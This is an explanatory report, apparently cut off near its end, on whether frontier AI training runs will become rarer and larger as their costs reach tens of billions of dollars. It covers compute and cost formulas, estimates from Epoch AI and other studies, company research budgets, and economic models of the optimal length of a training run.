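# Whether frontier AI training runs will become rarer and larger as their cost reaches tens of billions of dollars

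## What counts as a training run, a generation and a release

The AI models behind products such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini are neural networks, which perform many simple calculations using billions of adjustable numbers called weights. To train a model, developers pass huge quantities of text, images and other data through the network, and an algorithm adjusts the weights a little after each error. A final training run is all the computation that produces one named model. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a review by more than 100 independent experts, estimates the computing cost of a leading run at about $500 million and projects $1 billion to $10 billion for the next models. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, a dashboard that the nonprofit research institute updated in November 2026, shows training costs multiplying by about 3.5 each year. At that pace, the cost of a leading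 run would rise from $500 million to about $21 billion in three years.

A developer that has to find tens of billions of dollars for each training run might train less often and make each new model a much bigger jump over the last. Or it might keep adding to the model it already has and release small improvements every few weeks. Large jumps give the people who test, regulate and use these systems less warning than small ones. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes an "evidence dilemma", in which early rules may be ineffective or harmful, but waiting for conclusive evidence leaves the public exposed. A big jump in ability leaves less time between acting too early and acting too late.

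### Pretraining, post-training and compute

Developers build a model in two main stages. In pretraining, the model learns to predict large amounts of text and other data, and so picks up facts, grammar and patterns of reasoning. This stage takes weeks or months and uses tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. The resulting base model has broad knowledge but is not yet a good assistant. In post-training, developers refine the base model by giving it worked examples, rewarding the answers that people prefer and, increasingly, setting it problems in mathematics or programming that a computer can mark right or wrong. Training by reward is called reinforcement learning.

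Compute means computing work or the hardware that does it. Until about September 2024, most language models took roughly 100 times as much compute in pretraining as in post-training, according to Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025). Then developers learned to train models to reason step by step, and extra post-training became worthwhile. Leaving post-training out of a run's compute count made little difference in 2023, but it now omits a growing part of the run.

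The unit of compute is the FLOP, a single arithmetic operation. The formula in the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025), which explain the European Union's AI Act to developers, multiplies four quantities:

C = N × L × H × U

Here N is the number of chips, L the length of the run in seconds, H the peak speed of one chip in FLOP per second, and U the share of that speed that the run achieves in practice. Nvidia's H100 chip has a peak speed of 989 trillion FLOP per second. At half that speed, 100,000 of them would take about 117 days to perform 5 × 10^26 FLOP. Epoch AI estimates that xAI, Elon Musk's company, used that much computation to train its 2025 model Grok 4, the largest run in Epoch AI's key findings.

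Chips can share a run only if fast links let them work on one model together. A set of chips linked this way is a cluster. The largest clusters need a gigawatt site, a data centre campus that draws about a billion watts. According to Epoch AI, the Anthropic-Amazon campus at New Carlisle, Indiana, has 1.1 gigawatts of power, the computing power of about 700,000 H100 chips and a capital cost of $35 billion. By the Commission's formula, again at half of peak speed, such a campus could do about 3 × 10^27 FLOP in 100 days, six times the Grok 4 figure. Construction at this scale takes about two years. The lead time is the full wait from the decision to build until the first use.

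Developers spread the price of a campus over more than one model. The amortised cost of a run is the share of the purchase price that the run uses up. If the owner writes off $35 billion evenly over four years, a 100-day run on the entire campus costs about $2.4 billion. Making a model also takes more than the final run. Research compute covers final runs, experiments, synthetic data (training material that AI models generate) and models that are never released. Epoch AI estimated OpenAI's 2025 spending on research compute at roughly $9 billion, based on press reports about the company's projections.

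It is not always clear which compute to count as part of a final training run. For example, a large model may write practice problems for a smaller one, and Epoch AI leaves open whether the smaller model's total should include the compute that trained the larger. The European Commission needed a rule because the AI Act presumes that any model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP poses systemic risk, and such models carry extra duties. Its guidelines count the compute used to generate private synthetic data, including discarded samples, so a developer that generates 100 samples and keeps the best 10 must count all 100. They exclude failed experiments and the training of a "teacher" model whose outputs a smaller model imitates. Developers may use any estimation method that they judge accurate to within 30 per cent of the figure they report. Two acceptable estimates of the same run could therefore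 differ by a factor of nearly 1.9, which makes it hard to tell whether small differences between models are real.

### One base model, several releases

A release is any model that a developer offers to users under a new name or version number, whether or not it has a new base model. The Chinese company DeepSeek pretrained a model, V3, in late 2024. In January 2025 it released R1, a reasoning model made by post-training the V3 base. It released an upgraded V3 in March and an upgraded R1 in May, neither of which involved a new pretraining run. By DeepSeek's own figures, the May upgrade raised R1's score from 70 to 87.5 per cent on AIME 2025, a set of competition mathematics problems, and from 71.5 to 81 per cent on graduate-level science questions. V3.1 followed in August, and DeepSeek said it had made the base for that model by pretraining V3 on a further 840 billion tokens (fragments of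 words). DeepSeek thus made five releases in about eight months from one model pretrained from scratch.

A generation, which is rarer, is a newly pretrained base model that used clearly more compute than the same developer's previous one. None of DeepSeek's four follow-ups qualifies. The European Commission draws a similar boundary for legal purposes. It treats the large pretraining run as the start of a model, and counts anything the same developer does to the model afterwards, before or after it goes on sale, as part of that model. It would therefore count all five DeepSeek releases as one model. An outside company that modifies another developer's model takes on the original developer's duties only if it uses more than a third of the original training compute to do so, according to the Commission's *General FAQ*.

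There are three things to measure, and they can move in different directions. The gap is the time between two generations from one developer, and the step is the ratio of their training compute. The third measure is how often anything new reaches users, which is the only one most people see.

How often a developer releases models does not show how often it trains a new generation. Suppose one developer pretrains a new base model every three years, with 125 times the compute of the last, and releases a post-trained update every month. A rival pretrains every year, with five times the compute of the last run, and releases each model once. The rival has three times as many generations but one-twelfth as many releases. Version numbers are also an unreliable guide, because a higher number can go to a model from a smaller training run, as probably happened when OpenAI went from GPT-4.5 to GPT-5.

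The gap is also measured within a single company. If five developers each pretrain a base model every two and a half years and their schedules are evenly spread, a new one appears every six months, which an outside observer could easily mistake for a fast cycle at each company.

### How gaps and steps are related

Suppose that the compute of the largest runs grows by a factor g each year, and that a developer keeps up with this trend. If T years separate two of its generations, then

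step = g^T, or, the other way round, T = ln(step) / ln(g).

Epoch AI's dashboard gives g = 5 for frontier language models since 2020. A useful lower value is 2.5, the yearly growth in the computing power of newly sold AI chips, because training runs cannot grow faster than the supply of chips indefinitely.

| Gap between generations | Step if g = 5 | Step if g = 2.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Half a year | 2.2 times | 1.6 times |
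| One year | 5 times | 2.5 times |
| Two years | 25 times | 6.3 times |
| Three years | 125 times | 16 times |
| Five years | 3,125 times | 98 times |

Each whole-number version of GPT has historically used about 100 times more compute than the last, so a 100-fold step is a natural yardstick for a generation. That step takes 2.9 years at g = 5 and 5 years at g = 2.5. *Where have the really big AI models gone?*, an article on the AI news site Transformer, includes the same calculation by Josh You, a data analyst at Epoch AI. A 100-fold larger model every two years would require capacity to grow tenfold each year, which You called unrealistic. One every three years would require about fivefold growth each year, which might be feasible. OpenAI reportedly trained GPT-4 on around 25,000 of Nvidia's older A100 chips for 90 to 100 days, and a run 100 times larger would occupy about 800,000 H100s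 for months.

As long as g is constant, rarer generations and larger steps go together, because a developer that waits longer gets a larger step. Once growth slows, generations can become rarer without steps becoming larger. If g drops from 5 to 2.5, a developer that keeps its two-year gap sees its step shrink from 25-fold to about 6-fold, and one that wants a 100-fold step must wait five years instead of three. Steps become larger than before only if the gap grows by more than a factor of 1.76, which would turn a two-year cycle into one of over three and a half years. Slower growth in compute can lead to longer gaps, smaller steps or both, but it does not by itself lead to larger steps.

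Cost rises less than compute from one generation to the next because chips keep getting cheaper per unit of compute. With cost growing 3.5 times a year, the two-year step of 25 times in compute raises cost about 12 times.

### Why a step in compute is not an equal step in ability

Researchers have found that a model's performance improves by a fairly predictable amount each time its training compute goes up tenfold, so a model with 100 times the compute is not 100 times as able. They call this pattern a scaling law, and according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* it has held across a millionfold range of model sizes. This is an observation, and the pattern could break at scales nobody has tried.

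Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, put numbers on the relation. They combined 1,324 scores of 179 models on 38 tests into one scale of ability, and then fitted

ability = k × ln(training compute) + b

where k measures what extra compute buys and b the quality of the algorithms. With their average k of 0.168, a tenfold increase in compute adds about 0.39 points and a hundredfold increase about 0.77. For comparison, GPT-4 scores 1.60 on this scale and GPT-5 scores 2.65. A 100-fold step in compute therefore buys roughly three quarters of the distance between those two.

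Better algorithms add to the gains from compute. Ho and colleagues estimate that b rises by about 0.3 points a year at the frontier, so the compute needed for a given level of ability falls about sixfold each year. Over the 2.9 years that a 100-fold step takes at g = 5, algorithms would add about 0.85 points, slightly more than the compute itself. Progress need not come entirely in jumps, because developers can often apply a new post-training method to an existing base model and so deliver at least some of the algorithmic gain to users before the next generation.

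These figures are rough. The estimate of k comes from three families of Meta's Llama models with four models in each, and k varies enough between families that the yearly fall in compute needs could be anywhere from nothing to 50-fold. Ho and colleagues also assume that k is the same for small and large runs, which they lacked the data to check.

Another way to combine progress in compute and algorithms is to measure effective training compute, the amount of raw compute that would have given the same performance without new algorithms. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) estimates that it grows more than tenfold a year for pretraining. With g = 10, a two-year gap multiplies effective compute by 100, compared with 25 for raw compute alone. The paper warns against extending such calculations too far, because neither compute nor algorithms can substitute for the other over many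 orders of magnitude.

Some researchers think returns to compute diminish even faster than logarithmically. Gundlach, Lynch and Thompson (2025), in *Meek Models Shall Inherit the Earth*, model a system that learns to predict the next token from a fixed body of data, and find that each further increase in compute improves it substantially less. They conclude that a company whose compute grows exponentially faster than its rivals' will eventually have little advantage in ability. If so, even very large increases in compute would eventually bring improvements that look small to users. The argument is weaker where the training task changes, as it did when developers turned to reinforcement learning. Zhang, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities*, looked at some 7,000 versions of models from 2022 to 2026 and fitted the best score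 attainable at each level of pretraining compute. Their curves flatten at the top, partly because no model can score above 100 per cent on a test. On most of their six tests, a curve fitted to older models still described newer ones well, but in mathematical reasoning the attainable score kept rising at the same compute.

A smooth average can also hide abrupt changes in particular skills. Models became sharply better at adding large numbers once users prompted them to work step by step, with no gradual improvement as the models grew. Researchers still disagree about how predictable such jumps are, so a developer that knows exactly how much more compute it will use may not know which new abilities will result.

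## What runs have cost, and how fast the cost has grown

AI developers rarely publish what a training run cost them, so most available figures are outsiders' estimates based on the number of chips, the length of the run and the price of the hardware. In *The rising costs of training frontier AI models*, Cottier, Rahman and colleagues (2024) used one method to estimate the hardware and electricity cost of the final training run for 45 models released from late 2015 to the end of 2023. Each model was among the ten largest by training compute when it came out.

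### The trend up to 2023

Cottier and colleagues work out the amortised cost of a run from the speed at which its hardware loses value. The loss comes mainly from newer chips that do more work per dollar, and they put it at about 28 per cent a year. For runs much shorter than a year, the amortised cost is close to

run cost = V × d × t

V is the value of the cluster when the run starts, t is the length of the run in years, and d is the rate at which the cluster loses value, 0.32, which compounds to a loss of 28 per cent over a year.

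The hardware used to train GPT-4, for example, cost about $800 million to buy. By the time the run began in spring 2022, A100 chips had been on sale for about 21 months, and the cluster's value had fallen to roughly $455 million. The 95-day run used up 8.4 per cent of that value, or $38 million. Electricity brings the total to about $40 million, the figure in the study.

By this measure, the cost of frontier runs grew 2.4-fold a year from 2016 (95 per cent confidence interval 2.0 to 3.1), doubling about every nine months. The most expensive run of 2017, for the Go-playing program AlphaGo Zero, cost about $600,000. Pricing every run at cloud rental rates instead gives almost the same growth, 2.6-fold a year.

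Cost estimates for individual models are much less certain than the growth rate. Cottier and colleagues expect theirs to be accurate only to within a factor of three or four, or a factor of five for models trained on TPUs, Google's own chips, which it does not sell. Without the TPU models, the estimated growth rate is 2.9-fold a year. The method may also underestimate costs. Meta's training log for OPT-175B, its attempt to replicate GPT-3, lists a cost of $2,500 an hour for 793.5 hours, or just under $2 million, while the amortised method gives $700,000 for the same run.

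On average, AI chips account for 44 per cent of the hardware and energy cost of a final run, other server components for 29 per cent, the network between servers for 17 per cent, and electricity for 9 per cent. For GPT-3, OPT-175B, GPT-4 and Gemini Ultra, the study also counted the cost of experiments and the pay of researchers and engineers. With equity included in pay, staff made up 29 to 49 per cent of the total, hardware 47 to 65 per cent, and electricity 2 to 6 per cent. Between GPT-3 and GPT-4, the hardware cost of the whole project rose from $4 million to $90 million, but the staff share hardly changed because the number of listed contributors rose from 25 to 284.

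If costs kept growing 2.4-fold a year, the largest run would pass $1 billion by 2027. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, expected this sooner, saying in April 2024 that developers would probably spend close to a billion dollars on a single run that year. Epoch AI later estimated that GPT-4.5, which OpenAI trained in 2024, cost somewhat under $500 million.

### Why one model has several prices

Cottier and colleagues report several costs for GPT-4, and a headline could present any of them as "the cost of GPT-4".

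| What the figure counts | GPT-4 |
|---|---|
| Final run: lost hardware value and electricity | $40 million |
| Final run at cloud rental prices | about $80 million |
| Lost hardware value over the whole project, including experiments | $90 million |
| Buying the cluster | $800 million |

The rental figure was estimated from the average ratio between the two methods, about two to one. Public rental prices overstate what most leading developers pay, since they usually own their hardware or negotiate private deals. The purchase price is 20 times the amortised cost because the run used up only about 5 per cent of the hardware's original value. Someone has to spend $800 million before the run can start, which keeps most organisations out, but the $40 million is the better figure for judging whether the model was worth training.

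There is a similar gap between the price of a gigawatt site and the cost of one run on it. Epoch AI's *The finances of AI* estimates that a typical one-gigawatt data centre costs $38 billion up front and another $0.9 billion a year to operate.

Press reports also put OpenAI's 2024 spending on research compute at about $5 billion, roughly ten times what it spent on the final training runs of the models it released.

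### From FLOP to dollars

With an estimate of a run's compute, anyone can convert it into rental cost:

cost = C ÷ (H × U × 3,600) × P

As in the European Commission's formula, C is the run's compute, H is a chip's peak speed and U is the share of that speed achieved. The 3,600 converts seconds to hours, so everything before the P gives the number of chip-hours. P is the price of one chip for one hour.

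Take Grok 4, with about 5 × 10^26 FLOP. Epoch AI estimates that xAI used 246 million H100-hours on it, which is what the formula gives if U is 57 per cent:

5 × 10^26 ÷ (9.89 × 10^14 × 0.57 × 3,600) ≈ 246 million chip-hours

At $2 per chip-hour, the Grok 4 training run cost about $490 million. Epoch AI checked this by estimating how much value the chips lost during the run and adding the cost of electricity, and again got $490 million. The run's 310 gigawatt-hours of electricity would have cost $25 million to $62 million at the prices Epoch AI assumed. The agreement supports the prices but not the chip-hours, because both methods use the same count of 246 million. That count is based on what xAI disclosed about Grok 3 and on vague public statements about how much larger the Grok 4 run was.

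The result depends heavily on U. Denain and Wu (2026) assume in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* that pretraining achieves only 15 to 35 per cent of peak speed on the H800, a version of the H100 with slower connections between chips. At $2 an hour, a run the size of Grok 4 would cost about $800 million at 35 per cent and about $1.9 billion at 15 per cent. The cost also doubles between the lowest and highest prices they consider, $1.50 and $3.00 an hour.

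Reinforcement learning makes converting FLOP to cost harder still, because the model spends much of its time generating attempts at problems, which uses chips less efficiently than pretraining does. The main text of Denain and Wu's article assumes 5 to 20 per cent utilisation for this stage, while the appendix gives 1 to 10 per cent. At 10 per cent utilisation, a FLOP of reinforcement learning costs two and a half times as much as a FLOP of pretraining at 25 per cent. Cost could therefore grow faster than the FLOP count as developers put more of each run into post-training.

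### Growth since 2020, and the largest known runs

Epoch AI currently estimates that training compute has grown fivefold a year since 2020 and that its cost has grown 3.5-fold a year. These figures are consistent, because the chips that companies buy have improved about 1.49 times a year in performance per dollar since 2023, and 5 divided by 1.49 is 3.4. Epoch AI's 90 per cent interval for yearly compute growth is four to six, so by the same division cost growth could be anywhere between 2.7 and 4.0. However, performance per dollar was almost flat until mid-2024 and then roughly doubled as buyers moved to Nvidia's Blackwell chips, so a run that started just before the change cost far more per FLOP than one that started just after it.

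The 3.5-fold rate is well above the 2.4-fold rate that Cottier and colleagues found, which Epoch AI's *Data on AI Models* (2025) still gave in September 2025. The older rate covers the ten largest AI models of any kind at each moment since 2016, while the compute trend behind the newer one follows the five largest language models since 2020. Both rates are plausible, because the older study's interval without TPU models, 2.3 to 3.8, includes 3.5. Most of the growth in compute has come from using more chips, though longer runs and faster chips have also contributed.

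Estimates for individual runs vary a good deal in quality. Epoch AI attached a confidence label to each of its estimates in a 2025 list of models above 10^25 FLOP:

| Model | Estimated training compute (FLOP) | Epoch AI's label |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 2.1 × 10^25 | Low precision |
| GPT-4.5 | 6.4 × 10^25 | Low precision |
| Claude Opus 4 | 1.5 × 10^26 | Speculative |
| Grok 3 | 4.6 × 10^26 | High precision |

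Epoch AI expects the best-supported records in its wider database to be accurate to within a factor of three, and the speculative ones only to within a factor of 30. Where a developer discloses nothing useful, researchers may estimate a model's training compute from its test scores, based on how much compute other models needed to score as well. When Epoch AI tried this on models whose compute it already knew, the estimates were off by a factor of 2.2 on average.

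Estimates of GPT-4.5's training compute differ widely by method. For a separate estimate of OpenAI's spending, Epoch AI assumed that the company trained the model on 40,000 to 100,000 H100s for 90 to 165 days. The middle of those ranges is about 185 million chip-hours. Even at 30 to 50 per cent of peak speed, that would be 2 to 3.3 × 10^26 FLOP, three to five times the number in the table. The chip-hours also imply a cost of roughly $390 million, not far below Grok 4's. The increase in compute from GPT-4 to GPT-4.5 could therefore be threefold by one estimate and more than tenfold by the other.

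Public data show no clear jump in the cost of the most expensive training run in 2026. *The price of the frontier*, by Dror Poleg, charts the record cost month by month in 2023 dollars, using Epoch AI data. In July 2026 the record was still in the hundreds of millions, about ten times the cost of GPT-4. It rose about twelvefold between GPT-4's release in March 2023 and Grok 4's in mid-2025, or 2.9-fold a year. A tenfold rise over the whole period to July 2026 averages only about twofold a year.

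Either growth has slowed or the most expensive recent runs are missing from the data. The second is quite plausible, because the chart covers only models whose cost Epoch AI has estimated, and the leading developers disclose little. The $500 million figure is best read as the highest cost that outsiders have been able to estimate, and the most expensive run so far may have cost much more.

### How much of the research budget goes to final runs

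Denain and Wu used company accounts to compare the cost of final training runs with total spending on research compute at three companies. At OpenAI, the final runs of released models took up 9.6 per cent of a research compute budget of about $5 billion. The share was higher at two Chinese companies with much smaller budgets, at 12.3 per cent of $216 million for Z.ai and 22.6 per cent of $141 million for MiniMax.

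Z.ai and MiniMax had to publish their spending when they listed on the Hong Kong stock exchange in January 2026. Denain and Wu matched a year of each company's spending to the models it released in a year-long window starting one quarter later, because companies spend the money some months before a model appears. They converted each model's training compute into dollars with the formula above. To account for uncertainty, they repeated the calculation 50,000 times, drawing different values for utilisation, price and, where necessary, compute.

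MiniMax's share is the least certain because much of it comes from one video model, Hailuo 02, whose final run could have cost between $5 million and $51 million. Excluding the Hailuo models lowers the share to about 12 per cent, but that is too low because the total still includes research spending on Hailuo. Z.ai's research figure covers fees to outside computing providers but not servers it owned, so its true share is probably a little lower than 12.3 per cent.

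The OpenAI figure is uncertain because it relies on documents that the company showed investors in September 2024, which included projections for the last months of the year. They listed $3 billion for training and $1 billion as one year's portion of research compute that OpenAI was writing off over "multiple years". Epoch AI assumed two years and so counted $2 billion for research compute. If it had assumed four, the total would be $7 billion and the share of final runs about 7 per cent. Final runs are a small share under either assumption, but three companies are too few to tell whether the share depends on a company's size or on how close it is to the frontier. A company that follows others should need fewer experiments and so spend a larger share on final runs, which is true of MiniMax but not of Z.ai.

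Even MiniMax's share implies more spending beyond the final run than researchers assumed a few years ago. Cottier and colleagues assumed that a model's total compute was 1.2 to 4 times that of its final run, while the company figures imply total spending of 4 to 10 times the final run's cost. The company figures are broader because they include basic research and unreleased models. They also measure money rather than FLOP, and experiments tend to leave chips idle more often than a final run does.

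How easily a developer can train larger models depends on whether this other spending must grow with the final run. If experiments cost the same however large the final run is, a company that spends 10 per cent of its research compute budget on final runs could double that spending by raising the budget 10 per cent. If experiments have to grow in proportion, a $10 billion run would require about $90 billion of other research compute. The accounts don't show which is closer to the truth. They also don't separate out some large runs, since an expensive base model that a company trains and then abandons counts as research.

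### What Anthropic and OpenAI spend in a year

Compute spending at the two largest independent developers has grown about as fast as the cost of runs, or faster. Josh You finds in *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* (November 2026) that it is growing fourfold a year at Anthropic and threefold at OpenAI. The totals below cover both research and inference (running finished models for users). The 2024 and 2025 figures come from press reports collected in Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026), and OpenAI's 2026 figure is a commitment reported in Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026).

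| | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | $0.43 billion | $2.5 billion | $6.8 billion | Nearly $10 billion in the third quarter alone |
| OpenAI | | $6.8 billion | $16.3 billion | About $50 billion committed |

The two rows are not quite comparable. When Amazon or Google sells access to Anthropic's models, Anthropic pays for the computing and counts it as its own. OpenAI did not pay for the computing when Microsoft sold access to OpenAI's models. Epoch AI thinks that how this computing is counted could change its estimates of either company's compute by 10 to 25 per cent.

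Only part of the money goes to research. Epoch AI attributes $4.1 billion of Anthropic's 2025 compute spending to developing models and $2.7 billion to inference. OpenAI split its compute about evenly between the two that year. If Anthropic still spends 60 per cent of its compute budget on research, and final runs account for 10 to 23 per cent of that, the range at the three companies that Denain and Wu examined, then at its rate of compute spending in the third quarter of 2026 it would be spending roughly $2 billion to $5 billion a year on final runs. That would comfortably cover a billion-dollar run, which makes it more likely that the public record of costs is out of date.

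### When a single run would cost $10 billion

Going from $500 million to $10 billion is a 20-fold increase in the cost of the largest run. If the cost grows by a factor of g each year, this takes ln(20) ÷ ln(g) years, which is 3.4 years at 2.4-fold growth and 2.4 years at 3.5-fold. The dates in the middle column below are counted from Grok 4 in mid-2025. Those in the last column are counted from July 2026, assuming the largest run then still cost about $500 million, as the public record suggests.

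| Yearly growth in cost | $10 billion, counting from mid-2025 | $10 billion, counting from mid-2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 2.0-fold | Autumn 2029 | Autumn 2030 |
| 2.4-fold | End of 2028 | End of 2029 |
| 3.1-fold | Early 2028 | Early 2029 |
| 3.5-fold | End of 2027 | End of 2028 |

An error in the starting figure matters about as much as the choice of growth rate. If Grok 4 cost one-third or three times the estimate, the date moves by about 11 months at 3.5-fold annual growth and 15 months at 2.4-fold.

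Company budgets give a rough check that does not depend on Grok 4. If half of OpenAI's $50 billion budget for 2026 goes to research and a tenth of that to final runs, the company will spend about $2.5 billion on final runs this year. At the same proportions, spending $10 billion on final runs would require a total budget of $200 billion. If the budget tripled each year, it would reach $150 billion in 2027 and $450 billion in 2028, so 2028 is the first year in which OpenAI could afford a $10 billion run, provided that one model took nearly all the final-run money. GPT-4.5 took most of it in 2024. The trend does not show whether OpenAI could raise $450 billion in a year, which would depend on its revenue and borrowing.

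A $10 billion run would need a cluster worth about $113 billion, because a 100-day run on new chips uses up only about 9 per cent of a cluster's value at the depreciation rate that Cottier and colleagues used. At $38 billion per gigawatt, the cluster would amount to about three gigawatts, in a single connected system or a few closely linked ones. Spreading the run over 200 days would halve the hardware needed.

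## Economic models of how long a run should last and how many a budget buys

A developer that cannot afford a big enough cluster can train on a smaller one for longer. Spread over three years, the $10 billion run would need a cluster worth about $10 billion instead of $113 billion, but the developer could release a new generation only every three years. The main argument against such long runs is that chips and training methods keep improving, so a rival with the same budget could start two years later and finish at the same time with a much stronger model.

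### When waiting beats starting

In *The Effects of Moore's Law and Slacking on Large Computations* (1999), the astronomers Gottbrath, Bailin and colleagues asked how long a team with a large calculation should wait before buying its computer, assuming that the computing power a given sum buys doubles every 18 months. A calculation that would take less than 26 months on today's machine finishes earliest if the team starts at once. A team with a 41-month job should wait a year, then buy a faster computer and run it for 26 months, finishing about three months sooner than if it had started immediately. The 26 months is the time computing power per dollar takes to grow by a factor of e, about 2.72.

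Sevilla, Besiroglu and colleagues (2022), in *The longest training run*, built a similar model for AI. Their developer has a fixed budget and a deadline T. At time S it spends the whole budget on chips, and it trains on them until the deadline. If the computing power per dollar of new chips grows at a continuous rate g, the run delivers

E = k × e^(gS) × (T − S)

where E is the compute and k is a constant that depends on the budget. A later start raises the middle term, because the chips are better, and shrinks the last term, the length of the run. E is largest where its derivative with respect to S is zero:

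k × e^(gS) × [g(T − S) − 1] = 0, so T − S = 1/g

In this model, the best run length is 1/g regardless of the budget or deadline. A $50 million run and a $50 billion run should therefore last equally long, so rising costs alone are no reason to train for longer.

If a developer has to settle its training method at the start of a run, waiting brings better algorithms as well as better chips. The growth rate g is then the sum of the two rates of improvement, and E measures effective compute. In 2025 Epoch AI put the yearly improvement at a factor of 1.35 for chips and 3 for algorithms. The continuous rates are ln 1.35 = 0.30 and ln 3 = 1.10, so g is 1.40 and the best run length is 0.715 years, or 8.6 months. With hardware progress alone, it would be 3.3 years.

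By the same formula, a run of any length L achieves a fraction gL × e^(1 − gL) of the best possible result.

| Length of run | Effective compute at the deadline, as a share of the best |
|---|---|
| 3 months | 67% |
| 6 months | 94% |
| 8.6 months | 100% |
| 12 months | 94% |
| 18 months | 70% |
| 24 months | 46% |
| 36 months | 17% |

Runs of six months to a year are nearly as good as the optimum of 8.6 months. Losses grow quickly for longer runs. A developer that trained for three years would get about a sixth of the effective compute that the same money could have bought.

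The least certain input is the speed of algorithmic progress. Epoch AI's 90 per cent interval for it is 2 to 6 times a year, which gives a best run length of 6.1 to 14.2 months. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026) lists three estimates between 2.8 and 4 times a year, which would put the best length between 7 and 9 months. At the sixfold rate that Ho and colleagues found, it would be under six months. The rate of chip improvement matters less. If performance per dollar improves by 1.49 times a year instead of 1.35, the best length drops from 8.6 months to 8.

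### How long runs last in practice

Frontier runs have been shorter than this, but they are getting longer. Epoch AI studied 38 language models released since 2020, each among the five largest when it came out, and found that training time grew by a factor of about 1.4 a year (90 per cent interval 1.3 to 1.5). On that trend, runs would reach 8.6 months around May 2027, with an interval of August 2025 to September 2029. The trend also gives about four months for a model released in February 2025, as GPT-4.5 was, which fits the 90 to 165 days that Epoch AI assumed for GPT-4.5's run.

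Epoch AI's *Compute scaling may slow once training durations reach their limits* assumes that runs stop lengthening at one year, and its central estimate is that they will reach that limit in March 2029. A three-year limit would move the date to 2031. The page gives two different intervals for the one-year case, 2026 to 2036 and February 2028 to November 2030, so the date is only a rough estimate.

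Compute per run would grow more slowly once runs stopped getting longer. Epoch AI attributes about a third of the growth since 2018 to longer runs. Its rates since 2020 suggest a share of about a fifth on a log scale, with compute per run growing fivefold a year and run length growing 1.4-fold. At those rates, compute per run would grow 3.6-fold a year if run length stayed constant. It would then increase 13-fold over two years instead of 25-fold, and a 100-fold increase would take 3.6 years instead of 2.9. Developers could make up the difference by adding chips faster or by spreading a run over several sites.

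### Objections to the limit

Developers can add chips during a run instead of committing the whole budget on the first day. Sevilla and colleagues considered this case in 2022. If budgets are rising and a developer can use only the chips it starts with, it has a strong reason to wait for more money, and the best run lasts only 9 months at their growth rates. If the developer can keep buying chips as the money comes in, that reason disappears and the best run length returns to 1/g for hardware alone, which is 3.6 years on their figures.

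That calculation leaves out algorithms. Sevilla and colleagues added the missing case in May 2026, with chips arriving throughout the run and a training method that stays fixed from the start. Their condition for the best length L can be rearranged as

(h + a)L + ab × (e^(GL) − 1 − GL) ÷ G² = 1

where h, a and b are the growth rates of chip performance per dollar, algorithms and budgets, and G = h + b. Without budget growth this reduces to L = 1/(h + a), and without algorithmic progress to L = 1/h. With their 2022 rates L is 10.2 months. With Epoch AI's 2025 rates for chips and algorithms, and budgets that grow between 2.4 and 3.5 times a year, it is between 6 and 7 months. Adding chips along the way therefore makes the best run shorter than 8.6 months. Most of a growing developer's computing arrives late in the run, and a better method, chosen after a longer wait, improves the yield of all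 of it.

A developer might also improve its method partway through a run by saving the model's weights at a checkpoint and continuing with a better recipe. If half of each year's algorithmic progress can be applied to a run already under way, and it raises the value only of the computing still to come, the best length at 2025 rates becomes about 11 months. If all of the progress carries over, it becomes about 17 months. In practice, new data or training settings can go into an existing run, but a new architecture often cannot. OpenAI had this problem with its Dota 2 system, OpenAI Five, whose design the team kept changing during training. A copy trained from scratch with the final design needed only a fifth as much training to win 98 per cent of its games against the original.

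Another problem is that the model counts the whole price of the cluster against one run, when the chips go on to train other models or serve users. Accounting for that later use makes it cheaper to wait, which favors shorter runs. In the extreme case, a developer that could rent any number of chips for any period would wait until just before its deadline and then rent an enormous cluster for a few days. Sevilla and colleagues accept that their model does not cover small renters. But the largest runs use too much of the world's capacity for anyone to rent the chips at short notice, and a model cannot be trained efficiently on an unlimited number of chips. For a developer whose cluster is already in place, only algorithmic progress gives a reason to wait, and the limit on run length is 1/1.10 years, or about 11 months.

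Past runs give little evidence that developers decide the way the model describes. In a set of 95 runs assembled in 2023, the average run used a type of chip that was two and a half years old and cost roughly twice as much per FLOP as the best one on sale. Longer runs did not use less efficient chips than shorter runs from the same year, although the model implies that they would. The same was true among the largest runs. New chip generations arrive every one to two years, so developers who wait a few months often find nothing better to buy. Several researchers who train open models said that they did not plan around future hardware.

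Sevilla and colleagues argued that developers do not need to calculate the best run length. Many developers start runs at different times, so the largest model in any quarter will tend to come from the one whose run was closest to the optimal length. If so, 1/g would limit the length of competitive runs even if no developer has ever calculated it. The longest run in the 2023 data lasted six months, which is consistent with a limit of 8.6 months but equally consistent with many other explanations. For example, developers may release a model once further training seems worth less than the attention and customers they would lose by delaying.

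Other practical concerns favour short runs. Hardware breaks down, and a bug can force a team to throw away weeks of work. According to Meta's log for OPT-175B, a cluster of 128 servers could not run for more than a day or two without someone stepping in. Companies also dislike tying up money for years in a project that an unexpected advance could make worthless. Together, the objections move the limit by months rather than years. A run well beyond 18 months would make sense only if algorithmic progress slowed sharply or most of it could be added to a model in training.

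### What a limit on length means for the gap

If runs last no more than about a year, a gap of two or three years between generations has to come mostly from time when no final run is under way. A developer that trained one model after another would finish one every 8.6 months, or every 14.2 months if each run lasted as long as the top of Epoch AI's interval.

Waiting can produce such a gap. If a developer wants a model that would take 36 months to train with current methods and the chips its budget buys today, the formula of Gottbrath and colleagues, with the 2025 rates, implies that it should wait about 12 months and then train for 8.6, finishing after about 21 months. The developer could train smaller models while it waits, so an outsider might see frequent releases while the next generation was still a year from starting.

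### How many runs a budget buys

Time is not the tightest constraint on most developers, since final runs take up only a small part of their research computing. The number of runs that a developer can pay for in a year is

N = s × B ÷ C

where B is the yearly spending on research compute, s is the share of it that goes to final runs, and C is the amortised cost of one run. OpenAI's figures for 2024, about $5 billion and 9.6 per cent, leave $480 million for final runs. That is roughly the cost of GPT-4.5, so N was about 1.

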